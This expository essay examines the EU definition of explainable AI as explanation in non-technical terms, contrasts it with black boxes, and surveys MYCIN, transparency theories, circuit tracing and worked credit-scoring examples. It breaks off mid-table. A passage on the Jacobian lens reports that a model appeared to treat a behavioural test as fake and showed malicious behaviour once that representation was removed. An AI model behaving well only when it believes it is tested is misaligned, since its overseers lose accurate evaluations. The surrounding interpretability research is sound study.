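# Explainable AI and black boxes: the test of explanation in non-technical terms, and its critics

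## What does the definition say, and where does it come from?

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI or XAI) is a field of research and engineering that aims to let people understand how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems to estimate, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will jump bail. Some of these systems are black boxes, meaning that nobody, including their designers, can say why they produced a particular output. Work on explainable AI tries either to avoid building black boxes or to learn something useful about existing ones.

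Researchers have not agreed on what "explainable" means. In July 2020, an expert group set up by the European Commission defined an explainable system as one whose workings somebody can explain, without technical terms, to a person with no training in the subject. This non-technical criterion is an unusual way to classify a machine, because the result depends on what a layperson could understand rather than on what an engineer could measure.

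### Models, parameters and training

A bank might use software to help it decide on loans. The software contains a model, a mathematical procedure that turns information about an applicant into an output, here an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. Each item of input, such as income or existing debt, is called a feature. A simple model might multiply each feature by a fixed number, called a parameter, add up the results and approve every applicant whose total passes a threshold. If missed payments have a large negative parameter, a loan officer can easily see that they count heavily against an applicant.

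A programmer can choose good values for the parameters by hand or leave the job to a training procedure that works from past cases. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the technology researcher Michael Veale describe the usual training method for a legal audience. They compare each past case to a row in a spreadsheet whose columns hold a person's characteristics. Each row comes with a correct label, which for the bank records whether the borrower repaid. The training software typically starts from arbitrary parameters, compares the model's estimates with the labels, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The designers keep part of the data out of training and judge the model by how well it predicts those cases, not by examining its internal structure.

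A neural network is a model that consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero, and passes the result to the units of the next layer. Without the non-linear step, the whole stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, as easy to read as the simple model above. Even a very small network with 20 features, two intermediate layers of 100 units each and one output unit has 12,301 parameters: 2,100 in the first layer, 10,100 in the second and 101 in the output unit. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions.

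None of those 12,301 numbers is a rule such as "refuse if debt payments exceed two-fifths of income". The network may behave roughly as if it followed that rule, but nobody wrote it, and the training procedure did not have to produce it. An applicant's income feeds into all 100 units of the first layer, where it mixes with the other 19 features, and its effect on the estimate depends on their values. A person can print out every parameter and still be unable to give a reason for the estimate. Edwards and Veale call this the difference between explicit and implicit logic. In a rule-based program, a person has defined the steps from input to output. A trained model also has a logic, but its designers have usually optimised it for prediction rather than for human readers.

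### One refusal and several meanings of "why"

Suppose the network gives an applicant a 71 per cent chance of repaying. The bank requires 80 per cent, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

The bank could give her a global explanation, which describes how the system works in general. The system estimates the chance of repayment from twenty facts about an applicant, based on what happened to earlier borrowers, and the bank lends to those who score 80 or more. The bank could also give her a local explanation, which describes what produced her score of 71, for example that two missed payments lowered it more than anything else. This is probably what she had in mind. She may also want to know what she would have to change to get the loan. Or she may be asking the bank to justify judging her by other people's records, and inspecting the system's parameters won't settle whether that is reasonable.

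These questions also differ in difficulty. A bank employee could truthfully give the global explanation in plain English without knowing what produced the score of 71. The employee could work out both answers on paper if the system were the simple weighted sum. Credit scoring has moved from the easier situation towards the harder one. Edwards and Veale, drawing on the American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, describe a shift from complicated but comprehensible rules, which embodied human expertise, to complex and opaque systems that critics often accuse of making arbitrary decisions.

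### MYCIN and its rules

Computer programs could explain their conclusions long before the term XAI came into use. The best-known early example is MYCIN, a research prototype developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s to help diagnose bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN was an expert system. Its builders interviewed specialists, wrote down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and added a separate program that applied the rules to a case. A typical rule was roughly this: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is some evidence that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

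A doctor used MYCIN by answering its questions about a patient at a terminal. If the doctor typed WHY in reply to a question, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply, which showed how the answer would bear on the diagnosis. If the doctor typed HOW after a conclusion, it displayed the rules that had led there. These explanations were faithful, meaning that they matched what produced the output. Making them faithful took almost no extra work, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it used.

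Whether an explanation is non-technical depends on its audience. MYCIN's builders wrote its explanations for doctors, who needed to know what a sterile site was but did not need to know anything about programming. The doctors were non-specialists in AI but specialists in medicine, and a patient reading the same explanations would have understood little. Even for doctors the explanations were limited, because MYCIN's rules did not include the medical reasons for believing them or the strategy behind the order of the questions. A later program, GUIDON, combined MYCIN's medical rules with tutorial rules to teach students diagnostic strategy.

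Edwards and Veale think the explanation facilities of that period set a high standard that present discussions often overlook. The standard is high because trained models have nothing similar to display. By the 1990s researchers were studying whether they could analyze trained neural networks to extract meaningful rules like those MYCIN's builders had written by hand.

### The entry in the Assessment List

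The non-technical criterion appears in the glossary of *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI published on 17 July 2020. The first sentence of the entry for "explainability" defines it as a feature "of an AI system that is intelligible to non-experts". Under the second, a system counts as intelligible if its "functionality and operations" are something that "can be explained", without technical terms, to "a person not skilled in the art". The entry contains no example and no method for carrying out the test.

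The Commission set up the group in June 2018 as an independent body. Its members state that nobody may regard the document as an official position of the Commission, and that individual members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. The document is a questionnaire for self-assessment. More than 350 stakeholders took part in piloting an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). An organisation that develops, buys or uses an AI system brings together a mixed team, which might include designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers, to work through questions under seven requirements, of which transparency is the fourth. The glossary exists to help such teams understand the questions, so it would be unfair to read the entry as a legal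 definition, but people who borrow it for other purposes need to know what it leaves open.

The definition leaves several questions open. "Can be explained" refers to a possibility, so a system could meet the criterion even if nobody had ever explained it. The definition does not specify who must be able to give the explanation, whether the designers, the bank, or anybody at all. "Functionality and operations" fits a global explanation better than a local one. The definition also does not explicitly require the listener to understand the explanation, though one could argue that an account that leaves the listener baffled has not explained anything.

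The group asks for more in the body of the questionnaire. It says that, to the extent possible, organisations must explain AI-driven decisions to the people affected in a way they understand, so that they can contest those decisions. It also asks organisations whether they continuously survey users to find out if they understand the system's decisions. An organisation could therefore satisfy the glossary entry with a plain description of its loan system and still have to answer "no" to the question about surveys.

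### "Skilled in the art"

The second sentence uses the phrase "person skilled in the art", which is odd in a document about ethics because it is a term from patent law. The group neither defines it nor mentions patents. In patent law, "the art" is an invention's technical field, and the person skilled in it is an imaginary practitioner with ordinary knowledge and ability in that field.

Patent law needs this figure because inventors must disclose their inventions to the public in return for exclusive rights for a limited time. Under the European Patent Convention, the disclosure must be clear and complete enough for a person skilled in the art to carry out the invention. An applicant may therefore use the jargon of the field and leave out whatever any competent practitioner already knows. A challenger can show that a disclosure is inadequate by having a competent practitioner follow it and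 fail to make the invention work.

By adding the word "not", the expert group changed the audience from specialists to non-specialists. The explainer can no longer rely on shared training or jargon, and has to supply the background that a patent applicant may omit. The change also removes the practical check of whether the listener can rebuild the system, because nobody expects a loan applicant to rebuild a credit model after hearing how it works. The group's glossary contains no replacement for this check, such as a requirement that the listener be able to predict the system's next decision.

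There is also some doubt about which art the definition refers to. A cardiologist who uses a program to read heart scans is highly skilled in cardiology but unskilled in AI, and both are relevant. The natural reading is that the art is AI, since the entry concerns a feature of AI systems. On that reading, the cardiologist and the patient are both non-specialists, although an explanation that suits one may be useless to the other.

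### From "explicability" to "explainability"

The idea behind the entry predates it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for consultation on 18 December 2018 and the final Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019. In the final text, the group asked developers and users of AI to adhere to four ethical principles, which an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group also set seven practical requirements, including transparency, which it describes in a passage that appears in PANELFIT's *Transparency* as "closely linked with the principle of explicability" and as covering the data, the system and the business models.

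The third chapter of the Guidelines contained the first version of the assessment list, and the 2020 document is the final, revised version. The older term still appears at the head of its transparency section, which refers readers to a glossary entry called "Explicability", but the glossary entry is called "Explainability". Perhaps the group changed the word late and missed one instance, or perhaps it saw no difference between the two terms.

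The group used "explicability" in 2019 to mean a principle for people to follow in developing and using AI, whereas explainability in the glossary is a feature that a system has or lacks. A bank that refuses to tell applicants anything about its simple scoring formula would violate the principle, even though its system is explainable.

The 2020 document also mentions black boxes, in its transparency section rather than in the definition. The group concedes there that it is not always possible to explain why a model generated a particular output, or what combination of input factors contributed to it. It calls these cases "blackboxes" and says they require special attention. Other measures may be necessary, such as traceability (the ability to track data through every stage of processing), auditing, and open communication about what the system can do. The group says that how much explanation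 a system needs depends on the context and on how badly an error could affect human life.

### The Joint Research Centre's three entries

The criterion and the black box appeared together two years later, in a reference work from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2022) collected 230 terms in *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* because researchers and policymakers were using the same words in different ways. When a term had several useful definitions, they often kept more than one and ordered them by importance from a human-centred and policy point of view.

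"Explainability" has three definitions. The first is the entry from the 2020 assessment list, unchanged. The second is from a draft international standard, which defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way humans can understand. The third begins with methods and techniques that make an AI system's results understandable to humans. It then contrasts these with the black box, where "even its designers cannot explain why the AI arrived at a particular decision", and ends with the test of explanation in non-technical terms.

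The third entry contrasts explainable AI with black boxes but uses a different test for each. The non-technical criterion concerns whether a layperson can be given an account of a system's functionality and operations, while the black-box sentence concerns whether its designers can give the reason for one decision. The bank's network can therefore count as both explainable and a black box, because an employee can describe in plain words what it does but its designers cannot account for the 71 per cent.

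Estévez Almenzar and colleagues credit the third entry to Edwards and Veale's 2017 article, but there are reasons to doubt that the wording is theirs. The citation points to page 18, the article's first page, which holds the title and most of the abstract but not the quoted sentence. Edwards and Veale mention the algorithmic "black box" in that abstract to introduce a different argument, that a legal right to an explanation is unlikely to be a complete remedy for the harms algorithms cause. Where they describe trained models, they write that these "can be complex and incomprehensible to humans", with no special mention of designers. The entry's closing sentence is also identical to one in the assessment list, which appeared three years after the article.

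The compilers' account of their method suggests another source. For terms that existing glossaries lacked, they searched scientific articles, specialist blogs and digital encyclopaedias such as Wikipedia, which they credit elsewhere in the glossary. Encyclopaedia text on explainable AI contains almost the same sentence about designers, with "a specific decision" where the glossary has "a particular decision". This similarity does not prove who copied whom. The compilers most probably combined a general description of the field with the expert group's criterion and added a scholarly reference on the same subject. If so, the contrast between explainable systems and black boxes entered a Commission glossary without an identifiable author or any account of what it means for a designer to be unable to explain a decision.

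## What does it mean that designers cannot say why a model gave an output?

The designers of the bank's network wrote its code, chose the records of past borrowers on which they trained it, and can print all 12,301 parameters. They can also retrace the calculation that gave the applicant a 71 per cent chance of repaying. It takes 12,100 multiplications, some additions, and a last step that turns the total into a percentage. Someone working by hand would get the same result, though the multiplications alone would take about 34 hours at ten seconds each.

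The employee would still have little to tell the applicant. The worksheet would contain entries such as 0.82 for the thirty-seventh unit of the second layer, and nobody has a word for whatever makes that number go up or down. MYCIN's record of its steps, by contrast, was a list of rules that a doctor could read as reasons. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) writes that complex systems contain the information needed to produce their output, but not always "in the form of reasons that a human, no matter how skilled," could understand as an explanation.

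Designers can also experiment. Suppose they rerun the network with the applicant's two missed payments removed, and her score rises from 71 to 83, enough to get the loan. That is worth telling her, but it doesn't show how the network combines missed payments with the other 19 features. The designers therefore can't say whether two missed payments would cost the next applicant the loan until they run the network on that application too.

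Designers should be able to answer questions about their own choices, such as why the threshold is 80, why they trained on those records, or why the bank uses a network at all. A bank that answers these questions with "it's a black box" is confusing the network's internal logic with decisions that people made.

### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine Thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people, such as credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which they have to work.

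Suppose the bank used the simple weighted sum and kept the parameters secret. The applicant could not find out why it refused her, but any of the designers could easily tell her. Disclosing the parameters would remove this kind of opacity. Now suppose the bank published the formula as computer code. An applicant who can't read code would be no better off, though a friend who programs could explain it to her. The system is not a black box in the sense of the Commission's glossary in either case, because its designers know why it refused her.

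Even if the bank published everything about its neural network, the applicant, her friend and the designers would all still be unable to say why it gave its output. Burrell, quoted by Creel, attributes this opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in "high-dimensionality" and the demands of human-scale reasoning. High dimensionality means that a great many quantities vary together. The training procedure can use any combination of them that improves prediction, including combinations that match no concept people have. Only this third source of opacity fits the glossary's sentence about designers. The non-technical criterion mainly addresses lack of training, since it requires somebody to translate what specialists already understand.

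Technical training does little to overcome this third kind of opacity. Creel mentions physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who have to discard all but 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect every second. Some of them were considering using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to choose which collisions to keep. The new algorithms are faster than the old ones but so complex that nobody can reconstruct why they kept one collision and discarded another. Few users of AI know more mathematics than these physicists, yet some of the physicists called the change a nightmare.

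When a loan officer says that nobody knows why the computer refused somebody, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the officer is repeating a company's excuse, lacks training, or is right that even the designers don't know. The claim about the designers therefore needs separate evidence.

### What would count as transparency?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats transparency as the opposite of "blackbox-ness" and considers it at three levels. At the strictest level, which concerns the whole model, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The weighted sum passes this test, but a model that needs 34 hours of multiplication for one applicant presumably doesn't. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. The test depends on a model's size as much as its type, so a big enough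 linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The bank's network also fails this test, because people understand its 20 inputs but not its 200 intermediate units. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations blindly. In a linear model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People at high risk are presumably more likely to get vaccinated, so the parameter may be positive in a model without those features. Someone who understood that the parameter linked vaccination to flu could still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

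The third level is the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how the training methods for deep networks work, or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. If the designers retrained the network from different arbitrary parameters, they might get one that was equally accurate overall but gave the refused applicant a different score. Lipton adds that human beings have none of these forms of transparency, and a loan officer who turns somebody down cannot describe what happened in his brain either.

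Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. A person can have any one of these without the others. She also notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Lipton's third level covers only the training algorithm, but the applicant's question is about the algorithm it produces. Researchers can often trace the response of every unit in a neural network and still not know how much each contributed, or why another network would classify the same case differently. Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency.

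Her idea of run transparency shows that designers can sometimes fully explain a black box's output. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment on balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover this fault by reading the code. Similarly, if the two missed payments belonged to another customer with the same name, the bank can tell the applicant exactly what went wrong without understanding the rule its network has learned.

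Creel also criticises Lipton's first level. A person may follow one path through a program, for instance one that leads straight to an error message, without knowing how the rest works. She accepts that an explanation of a single prediction is useful, but does not accept that it can replace an understanding of the whole. The best recent work on large language models has this problem, because it explains one answer at a time.

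### How Anthropic traced one answer

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model released in October 2024.

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes correctly with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do something similar, or it might have learned in training to associate such sentences directly with "Austin", and the output would be the same in both cases.

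A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Its main components are attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and, between them, layers of units much like those in the bank's network. Most units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply read off what each one does. The usual hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

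Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the layers of units. The training penalises the new network for differing from the original and for having many units active at once. The second penalty pushes the new units to specialise. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, but only around a hundred are active at any one token. The researchers look at passages of text on which a unit is active and give it a label such as "Texas". They call these units "features", but that word can also mean an input such as income, so "concept unit" is a safer name.

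For a given prompt, the researchers then adjust the imitation so that it gives exactly the same output as Claude. They copy Claude's attention patterns and hold them fixed, and at each layer they add back the remaining difference between the two networks. They cannot interpret these corrections, which they call error nodes, but including them shows how much of the calculation the concept units leave out.

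Fixing the attention patterns also makes the links between concept units simple. The strength of a link is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activity of the first unit and *w* is the weight of its connection to the second. If a "Dallas" unit had an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "Texas" unit, it would contribute 2 to the "Texas" unit's total. The total is the sum of these contributions, as in the bank's simplest model. The researchers draw the units and links as a diagram called an attribution graph. They remove the parts that contribute little to the output and group units with related meanings by hand.

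In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" units activate "Texas" units, while "capital" units activate units that favour naming a capital city. The "Texas" units and the capital-naming units both activate units that favour the word "Austin". The graph also shows a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

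This describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer by a different route from Claude, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" units, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the units for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the corresponding units for California. Finally, they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" units and activated the "California" units, and the model answered "Sacramento".

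This is good evidence, much stronger than a plausible story. A model that relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin would have had no intermediate "Texas" step to replace. The researchers can now say that the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because it had represented the state as Texas, and rather than something that isn't a capital because it had represented the question as one about capitals.

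### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to measure precisely. The examples they published are the successes, and they believe that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the imitation, without its corrections, on a smaller, 18-layer model. The largest version produced the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of the prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the result. They also report that removing the minor parts of a graph typically makes it ten times smaller but loses 20 per cent of the behaviour it explains. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens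 of thousands of links. A diagram with a handful of boxes is therefore a further summary, made by people who decided which units belonged together.

The method leaves a larger gap in explaining attention. Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In another example, the 18-layer model had to finish the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. It correctly produced "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by directing attention, which their method doesn't explain.

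Some of the interventions are also weaker evidence than they look, because for certain early layers the experimental set-up guarantees that the effects will agree with the graph. The researchers rely most on changes in the model's actual output, such as the switch to "Sacramento", which the set-up does not guarantee. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, an earlier study of three circuits that other researchers had found in language models, also gives reason for caution about this kind of test. It showed that measurements of the circuits' faithfulness depended heavily on details of the experiment, and that under a more precise test two of the circuits were much less faithful than first reported.

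*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which the method also worked on a medical question, which is harder to check than one about state capitals. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and had Claude name one more symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances. The graph ran from the symptoms, through units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, to that answer. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model switched to decreased appetite, a sign of biliary disorders, its alternative diagnosis. A doctor would recognise this as a reason, but finding it took a research team with full access to the model.

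Other groups have since taken up the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a joint team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, replicated and extended it. Without such work, Anthropic would be the only judge of its own models. *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar two-step circuits for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose parameters Meta has published, and presents a system that automatically groups and describes the units, which researchers had previously done by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variants of a prompt, with other names in place of Dallas, to help interpret the graph. Automation should let researchers examine many more outputs, but this system also holds attention fixed.

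### Reading words from a model's internal state

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a different method, the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses it to look for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives used in calculus to describe how small changes in several inputs affect several outputs.

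At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for each token. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in those numbers would affect the last layer, from which the model's words come. They average the results over many positions in a thousand texts to capture the model's general tendencies rather than the peculiarities of one text. They can then apply this average to the numbers from any new prompt to get a ranked list of words that those numbers tend to make the model produce, immediately or later.

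When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. Yet its representations of "halfway" and "done" ranked high at the appropriate points, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. More importantly for safety, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared while a model was undergoing a test of its behaviour. When the researchers removed them, they sometimes saw malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. A developer who had wondered why the model behaved well in the test would then have part of the answer, which is that the model seems to have treated the test as fake.

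A ranked list of words falls short of an explanation. It shows that a concept is present, but researchers need interventions to establish how the model uses it. Unless researchers extend the lens, it works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool that captures the underlying structure only approximately.

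The lens also covers a limited part of what models do. The researchers call the collection of these word-related representations the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, when the researchers prevented a model from using its J-space, it still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and interacted normally, but lost its higher-order abilities. The J-space therefore plays no part in most of the processing behind ordinary output. The lens has one advantage over asking a model to explain itself, because it doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasoning.

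### Is "cannot say why" a matter of degree?

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic begin their paper by saying that the mechanisms behind language models' abilities are mostly unknown. They later call the gaps in their understanding "still unacceptably large" for anyone who wants to guarantee that powerful AI models will act as intended and remain under control. Anthropic invests heavily in research into these mechanisms and has an interest in presenting it as necessary, but the coverage figures support these admissions.

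*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on contributions from more than 100 experts. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, it describes how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities and behave in certain ways as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Predicting an output is not quite the same as explaining it. A developer can correctly predict that a model will answer "Austin" without knowing how it gets there, and circuit tracing can explain an answer that nobody expected. But developers who understood the general rules a model follows would presumably be surprised less often, so the difficulty of prediction is at least indirect evidence that they lack what Creel calls functional transparency.

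Researchers can now partly explain some outputs of language models, but for most outputs nobody can say more than that the arithmetic came out that way. Where a partial explanation exists, researchers can name an intermediate step and show that changing it changes the answer. They can do this for the Dallas question, but they cannot say why attention moved the information where it did or why training produced this route. The glossary's phrase about designers does not allow for such partial explanations.

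How complete an explanation needs to be depends on what someone wants to do with it. An incomplete account of the Dallas answer is enough to satisfy curiosity, but a safety auditor who wants to rule out hidden deception needs far more. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the important computation, and that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

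Designers are also no longer the obvious people to ask. Anyone with the right skills can trace circuits in a model whose parameters are public, and may then know more about a particular output than the engineers who trained the model. A system's status as a black box can change even if the system doesn't. The circuit-tracing work allowed some people to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, which nobody could do before, without changing any of the model's parameters.

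## Does the definition sort systems correctly?

A definition of explainable AI should separate the systems that people can explain from those they can't. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), which compares the legal and technical uses of the word, lists what people have to settle before they can call a system explainable: what has to be explained, to whom, by whom, and in what form. The High-Level Expert Group on AI settled the audience and part of the form by requiring a non-technical explanation, but left the rest vague or open.

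*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) calls the difference between global and local explanations critical, but a reader of the glossary can't tell whether a system has to allow both. The group also didn't specify who must be able to explain the system. If a bank buys credit software that only the supplier understands, somebody can still explain it, but the applicant may never meet that person. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that a trusted expert would have to translate the results of most current explanation techniques for a layperson. The group set no minimum or maximum length, so a single sentence and a two-week course might both count as explanations.

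These gaps matter only when reasonable readings of the definition classify the same system differently, which does not happen with very simple systems.

### A scorecard with five features

Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a scorecard. Each applicant gets points for five features, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points out of 100.

| Feature | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
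|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | two or more: 0 | one: 15 | none: 30 |
| Share of income spent on debt | over 40%: 0 | 20–40%: 15 | under 20%: 25 |
| Average age of accounts | under 3 years: 0 | 3–10 years: 10 | over 10 years: 15 |
| Accounts in good standing | none or one: 0 | two or three: 10 | four or more: 15 |
| Time in current job | under 1 year: 0 | 1–5 years: 10 | over 5 years: 15 |

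The points are invented, but the first four features are realistic. Lipton cites a technical report by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains its models on similar bands for late payments, debt ratio, account age and accounts in good standing. FICO uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

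The applicant has two late payments (0 points), spends 30 per cent of her income on debt (15), has accounts that are eight years old on average (10), has three accounts in good standing (10) and has been in her job for six years (15). Her total is 50, so the bank refuses her. She would have passed with 65 if she had made one late payment instead of two. She would also have passed, with exactly 60, if she had spent less than a fifth of her income on debt.

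She can check all of this herself in under a minute. If one of the late payments isn't hers, she knows that mistake is why she was refused the loan. The scorecard is explainable whether the definition covers the whole system or a single output, and whether it requires a short explanation or a complete one.

### The same arithmetic with 300 features

Now suppose the bank uses 300 features, each worth 10 points or nothing, and raises the pass mark to 1,800 out of 3,000. The applicant scores on 177 features for a total of 1,770, so the bank refuses her again.

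She is 30 points short, so any three of the 123 features on which she scored nothing would have made the difference, and there are 302,621 such combinations. The designers know exactly why the system refused her, and they could give her the full list of 123 items. If they picked three to keep the letter short, what they told her would be true, but it would wrongly suggest that those three mattered more than the other 120.

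Real features may also be hard to describe in plain English. Lipton points out that linear models, which add up weighted features, often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks. One of the 300 features might be whether the logarithm of an applicant's highest monthly balance, divided by her average balance, exceeds 0.4. A statistician can read that easily. A plain-English version, such as "whether your balance jumps around", would not let the applicant work out whether she gets the 10 points.

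Whether this system is explainable depends on how much the explanation must include. An employee could truthfully say, in non-technical terms, that it checks 300 facts about an applicant and adds up the points. But if the applicant must be able to learn what the 300 facts are and how the system measures them, a short, plain explanation is not enough. The bank could perhaps teach her enough statistics in a few weeks, but by then she would no longer be unskilled in the art. Under this stricter requirement, the definition is too strong, because it excludes a system whose designers understand every step.

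Lipton's argument that a large linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network also applies to long lists of rules and deep decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. In a tree 20 questions deep, an applicant answers only 20 questions and could read through her own path in a few minutes, but the whole tree may contain 1,048,575 questions. Such a tree allows an easy local explanation but no manageable global one. Lipton therefore separates the size of a model from the amount of work it takes to produce one output.

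A small network can be much easier to understand. One with two features, three intermediate units and one output unit has 13 parameters. If the features are income and debt, the bank can draw everything the network does on a sheet of graph paper, with income along one side, debt along the other, and shading wherever the network approves the loan. The applicant can find her position and see how far she is from the shaded area, without anyone having to know what the three intermediate units stand for.

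The large scorecard still has one advantage over a network of similar size. A feature worth 10 points adds 10 points for every applicant, whatever her other 299 answers are, whereas in a network a feature's effect usually depends on the other features. Lipton's argument refutes the rule of thumb that linear models are explainable and neural networks are not, but it doesn't show that the two are equally easy to follow at the same size.

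### A chatbot in one sentence

A chatbot learned to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, and it writes its answers by doing this repeatedly. Anyone can follow this explanation, and it is roughly true, although it leaves out the model's later training to follow instructions. If "functionality and operations" means what a system does and how it works in general, this explanation is enough to make a chatbot explainable.

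The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions large language models such as ChatGPT and goes on to describe the "black box" effect. Saying that a chatbot predicts the next word does not remove this effect. Suppose a student asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed, gets the wrong year, and wants to know why. Saying that it predicted the next word doesn't explain why it gave that year, because the
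same would be true of any other answer, including the right one, and of every other chatbot.

The definition is too weak on this reading, because almost every system passes. A stricter reading takes "operations" to mean the actual steps between the question and the answer. The chatbot then fails, because researchers can describe only fragments of those steps, such as the route from Dallas to Austin. But the scorecard with 300 engineered features probably fails too, even though specialists understand it completely.

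The choice between these readings depends partly on what an explanation is. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) compare five philosophical theories in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*. In causal realism, an explanation describes a chain of causes and effects, and the next-word sentence describes no such chain leading to the wrong year. In ordinary language philosophy, explaining means answering a question in order to produce understanding, and the sentence may be an excellent answer to a child who asks what a chatbot is. The expert group did not commit to any theory.

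Sovrano and colleagues also treat truth and explainability as different properties. They write that a wrong explanation can be a high-quality one, especially in science, and that highly correct information can be hard to use in explaining anything. Many people would object that a false explanation explains nothing, and they could read the word "explained" as requiring truth. But the group didn't state this requirement, which matters because plain accounts of black boxes may well be false.

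The group can more easily defend not requiring the listener to understand. Sovrano and colleagues define explainability as the potential of information to be used in explaining, whereas under most of the theories the act of explaining has to suit a particular listener. A textbook can be readable even if one student gives up on it. But before calling it readable, a publisher would normally want to know that some students had got through it, and the definition requires no such evidence.

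### Two questions, four systems

The Joint Research Centre's glossary contrasts explainable AI with black boxes, but the two are not opposites, because they depend on different questions. One is whether the designers can say why a system gave an output. The other is whether a non-specialist can follow a plain account of the system's inputs, outputs and general workings. Systems exist for all four combinations of answers.

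| | A non-specialist can follow a plain account | A non-specialist cannot follow one |
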